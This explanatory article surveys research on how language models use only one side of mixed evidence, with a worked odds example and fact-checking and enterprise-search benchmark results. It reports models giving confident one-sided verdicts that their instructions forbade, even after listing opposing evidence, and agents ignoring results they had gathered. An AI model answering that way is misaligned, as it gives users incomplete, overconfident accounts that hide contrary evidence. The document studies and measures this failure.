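# One-sided use of mixed evidence by reasoning language models

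## What it means to use only one side of the evidence

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can make the error of using only one side of the evidence when the evidence is mixed. Suppose an insurer gives a model the file on a warehouse fire and asks whether an electrical fault started it. The file records a badly burned fuse box and a week of flickering lights, but also petrol on the floor by the loading door and circuit breakers that never tripped. The model replies that the wiring caused the fire and cites only the fuse box and the lights. The evidence it cites is accurate, but its conclusion may be wrong, and someone who hasn't read the file can't tell that the reply leaves out the petrol and the circuit breakers.

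A model that reasons in writing has room to go through all the evidence, but its training may not reward it for doing so. The text a model writes on the way to an answer is its chain of thought. Researchers first got better answers from ordinary models by prompting them to think "step by step". *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers then trained models to reason this way without such a prompt. For a preliminary version of its R1 model, DeepSeek trained an ordinary language model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The reward depended on a correct answer in the right format. As training went on, the chains of thought grew longer and the model began to reconsider its earlier steps, often with a "wait" or an "alternatively". A model with this kind of training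 is called a reasoning-tuned model. The reward did not depend on covering both sides of a question, so a chain that skipped half the evidence and reached the right answer earned as much as a careful one.

In extended reasoning mode, a model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Many models let the user switch this mode off, so readers need to know the setting to interpret an experiment. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, the mode is off by default in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and on by default in Claude Sonnet 5, where users can switch it off. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 have no off switch, and OpenAI rejects requests to run GPT-6.2 Astra with no reasoning. A finding from a model with the mode off therefore describes a configuration that the strongest current models no longer offer. Even with the mode off, a model can write a short chain of thought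 in its visible reply. Outsiders often cannot read the chain a model writes in extended reasoning mode, because Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model and OpenAI does not return the raw text.

### The fire in odds

Evidence is mixed when some of it supports a claim, raising its probability, and some opposes the claim, lowering its probability. How far a fact moves the probability depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding that fact if the claim is true divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false. If investigators find a badly burned fuse box after 40% of electrical fires and 10% of other fires, then finding one has a likelihood ratio of 4 for the claim that a fire was electrical. A fact with a ratio above 1 supports the claim, one with a ratio below 1 opposes it, and one with a ratio of 1 doesn't change its probability.

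The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the rule for updating them: multiply the old odds by the likelihood ratio. Start the electrical-fault claim at even odds, which is 1, or a probability of 50%. Let the fuse box have a ratio of 4, the flickering lights 3, the petrol 1/6 and the untripped breakers 1/3. Then

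1 × 4 × 3 × 1/6 × 1/3 = 12/18 = 2/3.

A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 2/3 are a probability of 40%. The supporting pair alone gives odds of 12, or 92%, while the opposing pair alone gives odds of 1/18, or 5%.

One-sided use of evidence means answering as if only the supporting items or only the opposing items existed, when both were available and both mattered. In the arithmetic, this means setting every ratio on one side to 1. A milder version, giving one side too little weight, can also change the answer. A model that gives the petrol a ratio of 1/2 instead of 1/6 ends at odds of 2, or 67%, so its answer changes from "probably not" to "probably" even though it considered every item.

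Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the facts are independent once the claim is assumed true or assumed false, meaning that learning one fact doesn't then change the probability of another. Real evidence often fails this condition. An old fuse box might overheat, scorch and make the lights flicker whether or not it ever starts a fire. If the flicker adds nothing to what the fuse box already shows, the two facts have a combined ratio of 4, not 12, and the whole file gives 18%. Disregarding the lights for that reason is careful reasoning by a model. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) compares the probabilities that models state in courtroom games with calculated ones. To meet the independence condition, it multiplies the ratios only for trials whose evidence is roughly independent.

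The sum is a standard for judging a model's answer and does not describe how the model reached it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave nine open-weight chat models the results of coin tosses and measured how many new tosses each model's existing estimate was worth. For an ideal reasoner, 64 old tosses are worth 64 new ones, however the prompt presents them. When the prompt listed each toss, they were worth between 20 and 53, depending on the model. When it gave totals instead, they were worth between 9 and 151. When the totals were first written out in a reasoning step, the 64 tosses were worth 58 to 67 in both formats. Layout alone can therefore make a model give evidence too little or too much weight, even if the model does not favour a side.

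### Four meanings of "negative"

The word "negative" can be confusing here because people use it for four different things. It can mean evidence against a claim, such as the petrol. It can mean a negatively worded sentence, which may still support the claim. For example, "the wiring did not meet the building code" makes an electrical fault more likely. Doctors and investigators also use it for a recorded absence, or negative finding. In the file, "no breaker had tripped" opposes the claim, while "no sign of forced entry" supports it, since an arsonist would probably have had to break in. The fourth meaning is the answer "no", which depends on the wording of the question. Answering "no" to "did the wiring start the fire?" gives the same conclusion as answering "yes" to "did something other than the wiring start it?"

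A model that sometimes misreads the word "not", or that tends to answer "no", will get some questions wrong in ways that look as if it ignored one side of the evidence. Fixing either problem is unlikely to help when a model reads the evidence correctly and then ignores it.

### Where a side gets lost

A model can fail to use opposing evidence at three stages. It may never find or read the evidence, it may read it but give it no weight, or it may weigh it in its chain of thought and then give an answer that the weighing did not affect. Supporting evidence can go unused in the same ways.

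A model that searches for its own documents can miss one side of the evidence before it starts weighing any. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) distinguishes bias in how a model selects evidence from bias in how it interprets evidence it already has. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested ten models in small fictional worlds where they knew what every document supported, and logged each search, each document opened and each final answer. They compared models, not reasoning settings. When the user's message suggested a wrong hypothesis, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 percentage points, and the share of runs in which its searches found any opposing document fell by 41 points. GLM-5's accuracy fell by 21 points even though its searches found opposing documents as often as before, so the loss arose later, either in choosing which documents to open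 or in using the ones it opened.

Models can also adopt the wrong answer after opening the document for the right one. In another of their experiments, Xiao and Yu placed the document for the wrong answer first on the results page. Claude Opus 5 never adopted the wrong answer in the 58 runs in which it opened the document for the right one, but it did in 43% of the 142 runs in which it left that document closed. MiniMax M2.5 adopted the wrong answer in 66% of the 181 runs in which it opened the document for the right one. Opening that document more often would therefore help Claude Opus 5 but do little for MiniMax M2.5.

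*DeepResearch-Slice* (2026) gives a formula in which the probability of a correct answer is the probability of retrieving the needed evidence times the probability of using it once retrieved. It says that work on research agents has focused almost entirely on retrieval. But the formula does not distinguish failures where the model gave the evidence no weight from those where it weighed the evidence and then overrode it.

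Language-model agents often seem to ignore evidence they have already gathered. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, examined the records of agents working on scientific problems and found that in 68% of them the agent gathered a result and carried on without using it. The agents ran on GPT-4o, which is not reasoning-tuned, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose extended reasoning is off by default, and gpt-oss-120b, which is reasoning-tuned. The figure counts ignored results whichever way they pointed, so it measures a related error rather than one-sidedness itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models under study, also did the labelling.

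A model can recognize that the evidence is mixed and still ignore one side when it commits to a final answer. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) reports this in fact-checking, where models gave one-way verdicts on evidence that they could correctly describe as conflicting. Xu also points out that better searching can supply missing evidence but doesn't help a model that already had both sides in its prompt.

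### Telling it from an ordinary mistake

Sometimes a model should rely on one side of the evidence. If security footage shows a man setting light to the petrol, the likelihood ratio for an electrical fault is close to zero, and multiplying it by the ratios for the fuse box and the lights leaves it close to zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the limiting case, in which a fact that entails a claim gives it a probability of 1 regardless of the other evidence. Rules with exceptions work similarly. If the insurance policy covers fire damage unless the building stood empty for sixty days, and the warehouse had stood empty for ninety, the policy does not pay. A model that weighed the general rule against the exception and settled on an answer in between would be wrong, even though it would look balanced.

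A wrong answer also doesn't show that the model ignored something. The model may have used every fact and misjudged how much the petrol was worth. It may have reasoned incorrectly. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) describes a model that read that not all of six sensors had passed and concluded that some had, which does not follow. Or the evidence may have had little to do with the answer. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini picked the first-listed option on 79% of a set of opinion questions, compared with 37% by chance. Their rule for measuring bias is to ask the model each question with and without the suspected cause and count only the difference. They tested only models that are not reasoning-tuned, but the rule applies generally.

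Right answers can mislead just as easily. On the full warehouse file, a model that uses everything arrives at 40% and says "no". A model that uses only the opposing facts arrives at 5% and also says "no". To tell them apart, one has to change the file. The odds from the example give the probability that each kind of model should state for an electrical fault:

| What the model uses | Full file | Opposing facts removed | Supporting facts removed |
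|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 40% | 92% | 5% |
| Supporting side only | 92% | 92% | 50% |
| Opposing side only | 5% | 50% | 5% |

If a model neglects one side of the evidence, removing that side won't change its output. This test works better with probabilities than with yes-or-no answers, because a fall from 40% to 5% leaves the answer at "no". It also needs a control, because some models change their answers whenever the text changes. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* both rewords the evidence, which should leave the answer the same, and deletes a needed fact, which should change the answer or make the agent withhold it. The agent that the paper trains kept its answer after rewording in 92% of cases. In one deletion example, the agent had to give the birthplace of a museum's founder, and it replied that the evidence named the founder but not where she was born.

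Reversing a fact often reveals more than removing it. In the warehouse file, this would mean replacing the petrol with a laboratory report that the floor was clean. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, used a reversal to test a related question, whether answers follow the evidence or the model's earlier reasoning. They had a model write a chain of thought from one version of a passage, then swapped in a version with a different answer and kept the old chain. When the reasoning-tuned gpt-oss-20b continued from the old chain as its own thinking, it followed the new passage in 24% of cases. When it received the same chain in a new request with extended reasoning off, it followed the new passage in 78%. Deleting the chain lowered accuracy by 4.7 points in both set-ups, so a removal test alone would have missed the difference.

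A further test is to ask the model separately what the evidence contains. Xu showed each model the same claim and evidence in a new conversation, without mentioning its earlier verdict, and asked whether there was material support and material refutation. A side counted only if the model could quote a passage for it. Xu also set conditions in advance for trusting the replies. One was that a model had to recognise the conflict in at least 70% of the cases it had itself labelled "conflicting". GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 met the conditions. Mistral Small 4 and gpt-oss-120b did not, so their replies cannot settle whether they recognised the conflict. All four models ran with extended reasoning off or at a minimum. Xu acknowledges that even a valid reply shows only that the model can recognise the conflict when a question points to it, not whether that recognition played any part while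 the model was writing its verdict.

Replaying a case in stages can help narrow down where a model stops using the evidence. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) takes 43 recorded investigations, nearly all by Claude Opus 4.6, and cuts each one off just before the diagnosis. Seven models then read a single experiment from each record, then the same experiment with a working hypothesis to defend or update, and then the whole log. If a model interprets the experiment correctly in isolation and goes wrong only when it has a hypothesis to defend, it cannot have gone wrong because it failed to find or read the evidence.

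## Fact-checking claims that evidence both supports and refutes

A fact-checking system takes a claim and some evidence and returns a verdict. Most datasets allow three verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is not enough to decide. None of these fits a claim on which the evidence conflicts. A few datasets add a fourth verdict for such claims, which makes one-sidedness easier to measure. If a model answers "supported" or "refuted" when the dataset's label is "conflicting", it may have ignored one side of the evidence.

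People often look up claims that evidence both supports and refutes. In *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) turned yes-or-no search queries into about 11,000 claims, for a dataset now known as AmbiFC. Annotators marked which parts of a Wikipedia article supported or refuted each claim. For 15% of the claims, one section supported the claim and another refuted it, usually because the answer depended on place or time. For example, the claim that the legal drinking age is 18 is true in the UK but false in the US.

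Thorne and colleagues also trained RoBERTa, a small language model that outputs a label without writing any reasoning, and gave it the exact sentences the annotators had marked. When a section supported the claim overall, RoBERTa answered "refuted" 10% of the time if all the marked sentences agreed and 33% of the time if some opposed the claim. For sections that refuted the claim overall, disagreement among the sentences raised the rate of wrongly answering "supported" from 16% to 41%. Each section either supported or refuted the claim overall, so the results show that RoBERTa combined disagreeing sentences badly, but not that it ignored one side.

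### A verdict for conflicting evidence

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated, and adds a fourth verdict called "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". For each claim, an annotator wrote questions, answered them from web pages and chose a verdict. A second annotator saw only the claim, questions and answers, and also chose a verdict. If the two disagreed, new annotators repeated both steps, and the team discarded the claim if the verdicts still differed. The stored evidence should therefore be enough to reach the verdict without further search.

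The fourth verdict covers both claims on which sources disagree and claims that are true but misleading. One example in the annotation guidelines is "Alice has never lost an election" when Alice has only ever run unopposed. That evidence doesn't contradict the literal claim, so a model that answers "supported" has missed the misleading framing but has not ignored any opposing evidence. Some mixed evidence calls for a different verdict. Under the guidelines, "Poland has had no terror attacks" is refuted if there were none before 2015 and some afterwards, because a single attack makes the claim false.

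Conflicting claims make up only 6% to 8% of AVeriTeC, while refuted claims make up 57% to 62%, so a system that never answers "conflicting" can still score well overall. Researchers check for this with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a system finds most of the claims with a given label and seldom applies the label wrongly. The first system that Schlichtkrull and colleagues built scored 0.15 on conflicting claims, even with the annotators' evidence. It classified each answer in the evidence as supporting, refuting or irrelevant, and returned "conflicting" whenever it found both support and refutation. Only 10% of those verdicts were right, since the system often mistook background information for refutation.

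Later systems based on chat models made the opposite mistake. *Evidence-backed Fact Checking using RAG and Few-Shot In-Context Learning with LLMs* (Singhal, Patwa and colleagues, 2024) reported F1 scores on conflicting claims of 0.15 for Qwen2, 0.12 for Mixtral and 0 for Llama 3.1 70B. None of these models is reasoning-tuned. The prompt partly caused this, because it told the model to answer "refuted" if any evidence contradicted the claim, and every claim with conflicting sources meets that condition.

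In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) compared trained classifiers, Llama 3.1 and two leading competition systems, and found that these systems returned "refuted" too often on AVeriTeC. Llama 3.1 70B, which is not reasoning-tuned but was instructed to think step by step, scored 0 on conflicting claims when it worked from retrieved evidence. Random guessing scored 0.14, and the best system scored 0.22. AVeriTeC's mix of labels cannot fully explain the excess of "refuted" answers, because the same Llama model gave that answer on more than 85% of the claims in a climate dataset where fewer than 20% had that label. Usmanova and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the "conflicting" label, which requires annotators to make two different judgements at once.

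These systems mostly worked from documents found by a search, so a one-sided verdict could mean that the search had missed evidence for the other side. When Usmanova and colleagues gave the Llama models the annotators' evidence instead, accuracy on AVeriTeC rose by 14 to 16 percentage points. A test of whether a model ignores evidence it already has must include both sides in the prompt.

### Giving the model both sides

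Xu did this by skipping search and giving each model a claim with the questions and answers that AVeriTeC's annotators had collected for it. The test set contained 285 claims, of which AVeriTeC labels 150 conflicting, 35 not enough evidence, 50 supported and 50 refuted. Conflicting claims are far more common in this set than in the full dataset, so the results are not an estimate of how often the error would occur in everyday fact-checking.

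The model had to choose between "supports", "refutes", "not enough info" and "conflicting". "Supports" and "refutes" are directional verdicts because they take a side. Xu calls a directional verdict on a conflicting claim a Cherry-pick Override, or an override for short.

The prompt pushed hard towards "conflicting". It told the model to prefer that verdict under any of four conditions:

- the evidence supports one part of the claim and refutes another
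- the evidence both supports and refutes the same part
- the claim is literally true but leaves out context that would change the impression
- the claim puts a true fact or figure in a misleading frame

The prompt also included an instruction not to label such a case "refutes", and three worked examples, all ending in "conflicting". The model replied with one to three sentences of reasoning, then its verdict, then a confidence between 0 and 1. In the main comparison, Xu switched extended reasoning off or set it as low as each model allowed, so the models wrote a short rationale but no long chain of thought.

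One claim in the set is "face masks cause hypoxia" (a lack of oxygen in the body). The evidence refutes this for healthy people, but according to one passage, long use of N-95 masks could raise carbon dioxide in patients who already have lung disease. AVeriTeC labels the claim conflicting. Xu first gave it to a panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which decides by majority vote. The two Claude models use extended reasoning only when the user turns it on, and GPT-4o-mini is not reasoning-tuned. The panel answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96. The verdict is defensible because the claim is general and the passage about lung patients concerns carbon dioxide, not oxygen. But someone who saw only the verdict would not learn that the answer might differ for some patients.

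The evidence conflicts more clearly on the claim that chain migration lets someone bring dozens of relatives to the United States. According to the evidence, nobody can directly sponsor an aunt, uncle or cousin, but a naturalised citizen can sponsor a parent, who can later sponsor the parent's own siblings. The panel also answered "refutes" for this claim, with an average confidence of 0.91, although this indirect route is what people usually mean by "chain migration".

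Xu then ran four newer models individually on these claims and on 250 more from VitaminC, a dataset introduced in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021). VitaminC pairs a passage that supports a claim with a similar one that refutes it, taken from Wikipedia pages before and after an edit. Xu created 100 claims with conflicting evidence by putting both passages in the prompt. Some of these conflicts may only reflect an update, in which case going with the newer passage is correct. The VitaminC results are therefore weaker evidence of one-sidedness than the AVeriTeC results.

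The table gives the share of claims that each model judged supported or refuted but that the dataset labeled "conflicting" or "not enough info".

| Model | AVeriTeC, conflicting | AVeriTeC, not enough evidence | VitaminC, conflicting | VitaminC, not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% | 38% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 38% | 42% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% | 24% | 44% |
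| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% | 36% | 48% |

All four models took a side on at least a fifth of the conflicting claims, despite a prompt that discouraged this. Their ranking means little, since gpt-oss-120b took a side most often on AVeriTeC and least often on VitaminC. Mistral Small 4 had the lowest rate on AVeriTeC partly because it used "conflicting" more freely. It gave that verdict on 18% of the claims whose evidence pointed one way, and its accuracy on all such claims was 68%, the lowest of the four models.

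A model's override rate can vary with the company that hosts it. Xu ran gpt-oss-120b on two hosting services with the same prompt, the same claims and settings meant to remove randomness, but the verdicts matched on only 78% of claims. The override rate was 48% on the first service and 39% on the second, a gap larger than some of the differences between models.

### Conflict, or any reason to hold back?

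Overrides may have little to do with conflict, judging by the "not enough evidence" columns in the table. On VitaminC, three of the four models took a side more often when the evidence was insufficient than when it conflicted, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so equally often. The earlier panel took a side on 17% of the insufficient AVeriTeC claims and 19% of the conflicting ones. A model that gives a firm answer without adequate evidence for either side is not ignoring one of them, so part of the override rate probably reflects a general tendency to answer rather than withhold judgement. Xu mentions but does not test the theory that training rewards confident guesses over admissions of uncertainty.

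On AVeriTeC, the gap between the two errors is wider for some models. GPT-5.6 Terra took a side on 29% of claims with conflicting evidence and 9% of claims with insufficient evidence, though the 9% is only three of 35 claims.

The labels are also open to dispute. Schlichtkrull and colleagues had new annotators redo 100 AVeriTeC claims and measured agreement of 0.619, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. They gave no separate figure for conflicting claims, and a sample of 100 would contain only about six. Xu had two reviewers independently judge, under written rules, whether the verdict on each of 20 claims should preserve a conflict. Both reviewers said no for 15 claims. One marked three of the other five as conflicting, and the other marked the remaining two.

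One reason may be that some of the claims are too unclear to check. One person read the same 20 claims without the evidence and judged that 9 had no definite meaning to check, mostly because they gave no date or relied on an undefined word such as "secure" or "unfair". Xu never completed the full review, and presents every rate as agreement with the dataset, not as a confirmed error rate. Some overrides may be verdicts that a careful human would also give, but 20 claims are too few to estimate how many.

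### How much depends on the instructions

Instructions affected overrides more than the choice of model did. Xu reran the AVeriTeC claims with a neutral prompt that only named the four verdicts and explained each in a clause. The differences between the models almost disappeared, as overrides rose to 63% for GPT-5.6 Terra, 64% for Claude Sonnet 5, 63% for gpt-oss-120b and 59% for Mistral Small 4.

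Xu also tried an intermediate prompt that kept a proper definition of "conflicting" and the instruction not to turn mixed cases into "refutes", but dropped the four conditions and the examples. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate stayed at 29%, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose by 3 points, which could be chance. gpt-oss-120b's rate rose to 62% and Mistral Small 4's to 47%. The two proprietary models therefore needed the definition and the instruction but not the examples.

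The neutral figures probably overstate one-sidedness. AVeriTeC's "conflicting" label includes claims that are true but misleading, and a model given only a short definition of the label has little reason to apply it to them. Some of the extra directional verdicts may occur because the model does not know how broadly the dataset defines the word. But many users would ask a model to check a claim without defining "conflicting", and the neutral prompt is closer to what they would write.

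Pushing the model towards "conflicting" also caused errors. On the 100 claims whose evidence pointed one way, the detailed prompt produced between 2 and 15 more false "conflicting" verdicts than the neutral one, depending on the model. Xu writes at one point that the detailed prompt reduced these false verdicts, but the reported figures show an increase.

Removing the fourth verdict had the largest effect. When Xu let Claude Haiku 4.5 choose only between "supports", "refutes" and "not enough info", the model answered "supports" or "refutes" for 84% of the claims with conflicting evidence. It could have answered "not enough info", but that would have been inaccurate because the evidence was plentiful but divided.

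### Noticing the conflict and still taking a side

An override could mean that the model never noticed the second side. Xu checked this by asking each model, in a separate conversation, whether the evidence both supported and refuted the claim. GPT-5.6 Terra reported both sides for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had given a directional verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. The two models reported both sides for only 8% and 12% of the claims with one-sided evidence that they had judged correctly, so the question did not simply prompt them to see conflict everywhere.

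The answer remains open for gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Small 4. They reported both sides in only 56% and 54% of the claims they had themselves called conflicting, short of the 70% that Xu required. Both models met Xu's other two conditions. Each reported both sides in fewer than half of the one-sided claims it had judged correctly, and the gap between its overrides and those one-sided claims was too large for chance to explain.

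GPT-5.6 Terra did not report both sides in the remaining 15 overrides. In some of those, it may really have failed to notice the conflict. But it also failed to report both sides in 21% of the claims it had correctly called conflicting, so the question misses some conflicts that the model can detect.

In another experiment, Xu had each model list the items of evidence for and against the claim, then gave it the claim, the evidence and its own list in a new conversation and asked for a verdict under the detailed prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra still gave 27 directional verdicts on conflicting claims, and in 18 of them its list contained items for the other side. The same was true of 23 of 33 such verdicts from Claude Sonnet 5, 27 of 58 from gpt-oss-120b and 13 of 37 from Mistral Small 4. The median number of items overruled was two.

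A model can reasonably overrule two opposing items if they are weak, and Xu did not measure their strength. Items counted as opposing if the model had listed them that way. However, the models were instructed to prefer "conflicting" whenever the evidence contained both supporting and refuting elements, whether for the same part of a claim or for different parts. A model that listed substantial items on both sides had already found such evidence, but it then gave a different verdict, contrary to its instructions.

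The models may also have relied on prior knowledge of the claims. AVeriTeC's claims come from published fact-checks, the latest from 2021. Usmanova and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a sample of 63 AVeriTeC claims without evidence, and it got 81% of the verdicts right, compared with 87% when it had the annotators' evidence. They do not report its reasoning setting. If a model can usually predict the verdict from the claim alone, it may keep that verdict after reading evidence that should have changed it. Running Xu's four models without evidence would show how often their overrides match the verdicts they give from the claim alone.

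Probabilities from gpt-oss-120b suggest that it settled on its answer while writing its short rationale. Xu recorded the probability the model gave each possible word when it wrote the verdict. The chosen verdict had a probability of at least 0.99998 in all 279 usable replies. In the 57 overrides among them, "conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely words. By then, the model had written sentences supporting one side. These figures cannot show whether the model considered "conflicting" earlier, or whether a longer chain of thought would have led it there.

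### Voting, confidence and a second check

Xu also tested ways of catching overrides without changing the model. Majority voting discarded some correct warnings. Of the 27 panel overrides with a complete set of votes, 14 were unanimous. In the other 13, one model chose neither "supports" nor "refutes", and the other two outvoted it. One of these 13 involved the claim that waving the British flag would lead to arrest. According to the evidence, this is generally false, but flag displays can be a public-order matter in Northern Ireland. One model answered "conflicting", two answered "refutes", and the panel returned "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.89.

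If a single vote for "conflicting" stops the panel from taking a side, overrides fall from 19% to 10% of the conflicting claims. But accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence also falls, from 78% to 67%, because one model's mistaken vote for "conflicting" blocks a correct verdict.

Accepting only confident verdicts has a similar problem. The panel's average confidence was 0.90 on overrides and 0.93 on correct directional verdicts, a gap too small to separate them. Requiring at least 0.90 cut overrides to 11% but also lowered accuracy on one-sided claims to 65%. The verdict on face masks, at 0.96, would pass every threshold that Xu tried. A model's confidence may be a fair guide to which side has stronger evidence but give little indication that the other side has evidence too.

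In a second check, Claude Haiku 4.5 split each claim into parts and marked whether the evidence on each part was mixed. It flagged 13 of the panel's 28 overrides, but also 21 of the 100 claims with one-sided evidence. For example, it flagged a claim that the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg was known for a gruelling fitness regime because of a minor detail, although the evidence overwhelmingly supported the claim. Combining this check with the 0.90 confidence threshold reduced overrides to 6%, but also reduced accuracy on one-sided claims to 56%.

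Confidence and the structure of the evidence carry different information. Xu trained a simple statistical model to rank directional verdicts by how likely the claim was to have conflicting evidence, and the model ranked them better with both kinds of information than with confidence alone. However, combining the two was not a reliably better rule for accepting or rejecting verdicts. Compared with a confidence threshold that accepted the same share of verdicts, the combined check made fewer errors at one acceptance rate and more at another.

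### Listing the evidence before the verdict

Decomposition means having the model list the evidence for and against a claim before it gives a verdict. In principle, this should help when a model can identify evidence on both sides but bases its verdict on only one. The table compares Xu's results with and without the list, again with extended reasoning off or minimal. The rates without the list differ slightly from those above because Xu counted only claims with usable replies in both conditions.

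| Model | Overrides, no list | Overrides, with list | False "conflicting", no list | False "conflicting", with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 18% | 9% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 22% | 5% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 39% | 4% | 4% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 22% | 25% | 18% | 13% |

Three models made fewer overrides, but each still made more than half as many as before. GPT-5.6 Terra made 17 fewer, but it also called 11 more one-sided claims conflicting, so much of its apparent improvement came from using "conflicting" more often, whether or not the evidence was mixed. gpt-oss-120b showed the clearest improvement of the four models, with 14 fewer overrides and no increase in false "conflicting" verdicts. The small changes for Mistral Small 4 could be due to chance.

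More individual verdicts changed than the net figures show. Listing the evidence corrected 24 of GPT-5.6 Terra's 44 overrides, but the model still had 27 afterwards, so 7 must have been new. For Mistral Small 4, it corrected 14 and introduced 19. The models could ignore their lists, whereas some other methods compute the answer from a graph of arguments or have separate agents argue each side.

The value of decomposition also depends on how common conflicting claims are. Xu's sample contained more conflicting claims than one-sided ones, which is unusual. In 1,000 claims distributed like AVeriTeC's test set, about 63 would be conflicting and 875 one-sided. At the rates Xu measured, listing the evidence would prevent about 7 overrides by GPT-5.6 Terra but add about 96 false "conflicting" verdicts. For gpt-oss-120b, it would prevent about 6 overrides and add no false "conflicting" verdicts.

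## Answering from many documents that disagree

An assistant that searches a company's files may have to build an answer from dozens of messages, meeting transcripts and bug reports, while a fact-checker usually works from a few passages about one claim. The assistant can go wrong by using only some of these documents. *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tests this on the files of an invented software company with 530 employees, 30 products and 39,190 records. The questions include who reviewed a planning document and which customer has the most unresolved bugs.

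Search caused most of the difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored an average of 25 out of 100 when it had to find the records itself, 77 when the prompt contained every record about the relevant product, and 86 when it contained only the records needed for the answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 19, 59 and 77 in the same three conditions. DeepSeek-R1 always writes a long chain of thought, but users can switch off Gemini 2.5 Flash's extended reasoning mode, and the error analysis does not report which setting was used.

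Even when given exactly the right records, DeepSeek-R1 scored zero on 108 of the 815 answerable questions and Gemini on 71. Choubey and colleagues read 50 of these failures for each model.

| Type of failure | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 15 | 2 |
| Incorrect reasoning | 24 | 32 |
| Incomplete use of the evidence | 11 | 16 |

DeepSeek-R1 sometimes gave no answer because its chain of thought used up the output limit. The incorrect reasoning often consisted of assuming that people who discussed an earlier release had also worked on it. If the 50 failures were typical, each model scored zero on about 3% of all questions because it used the evidence incompletely. That estimate excludes answers that missed some evidence but earned partial marks.

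One question was which customer had the most active bugs. To answer it, a model must collect every reported bug, remove those that a code change has fixed, and add back any that someone later reopened. Both models counted only the reopened bugs and left out those that had never been resolved. The missing bugs count against a model's answer only if including them would put a different customer in the lead, so the models may not have ignored opposing evidence. Both models date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current models.

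### Finding every answer in the documents

*Benchmarking LLM’s Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly whether models leave out a side. The benchmark has 1,814 questions, such as whether to avoid dairy during a cold, with an average of 9.6 web pages per question. The pages gave incompatible answers to 57% of the questions. A model had to group the pages by the answer they supported, state each answer and list the reasons for it.

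On a scale where 1 means recovering every answer, GPT-4.1 scored 0.45, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.36 and humans 0.51. The low human score suggests that the marking was strict, since it relied on set keywords and could miss a correct answer worded differently. GPT-4.1 found the competing answers almost as well as people did, but it recovered far fewer of the reasons behind them, scoring 0.16 against 0.28. GPT-4.1 is not reasoning-tuned, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet uses extended reasoning only when the user turns it on.

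### Varying number, repetition and order

When documents disagree, a model might follow the better evidence, the side with more documents or whichever document comes first. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) introduces GroupQA, a dataset built to separate some of these influences, with 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as "Does caffeine improve long-term memory?", and 15,058 documents. For each question, Naphade searched the web for both the claim and its negation and kept the most relevant paragraph from each page. Language models then labelled each document as favouring "yes" or "no" and rated its strength by whether it cited data or experts. A manual check of 100 documents found 99% of the "yes" and "no" labels correct.

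Three quarters of the documents were rated "weak". Naphade considered the strength ratings too subjective to use in the experiments, so GroupQA shows how the number, wording and order of documents affect an answer, but not whether models give strong documents more weight.

Three of the four main models are reasoning-tuned (DeepSeek-R1-8B, Qwen3-32B and a Gemini 2.5 model that the paper abbreviates to "Gemini-2.5-FL"), and the fourth, Llama 3.1 70B, is not. The standard prompts asked for an immediate "yes" or "no", or for a probability of each, and Naphade reports no extended reasoning setting. In a separate check, telling the models to reason step by step changed their probabilities by less than half a percentage point. Naphade concludes that the models' reasoning mostly justifies an answer they already hold. However, this instruction came only after the models had answered, so the check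 is weak evidence about models that reason first.

When the prompt included all the documents for a question, the models changed the answer they had given without documents on 10% to 22% of questions. Their final answers matched the majority of the documents 68% to 73% of the time. Naphade also reports that larger models' probabilities shift less, but the figures are hard to reconcile. A trend line fitted to ten models predicts an average shift of about 0.12 for a model the size of Llama 3.1 70B, while the reported shift for that model is 0.007.

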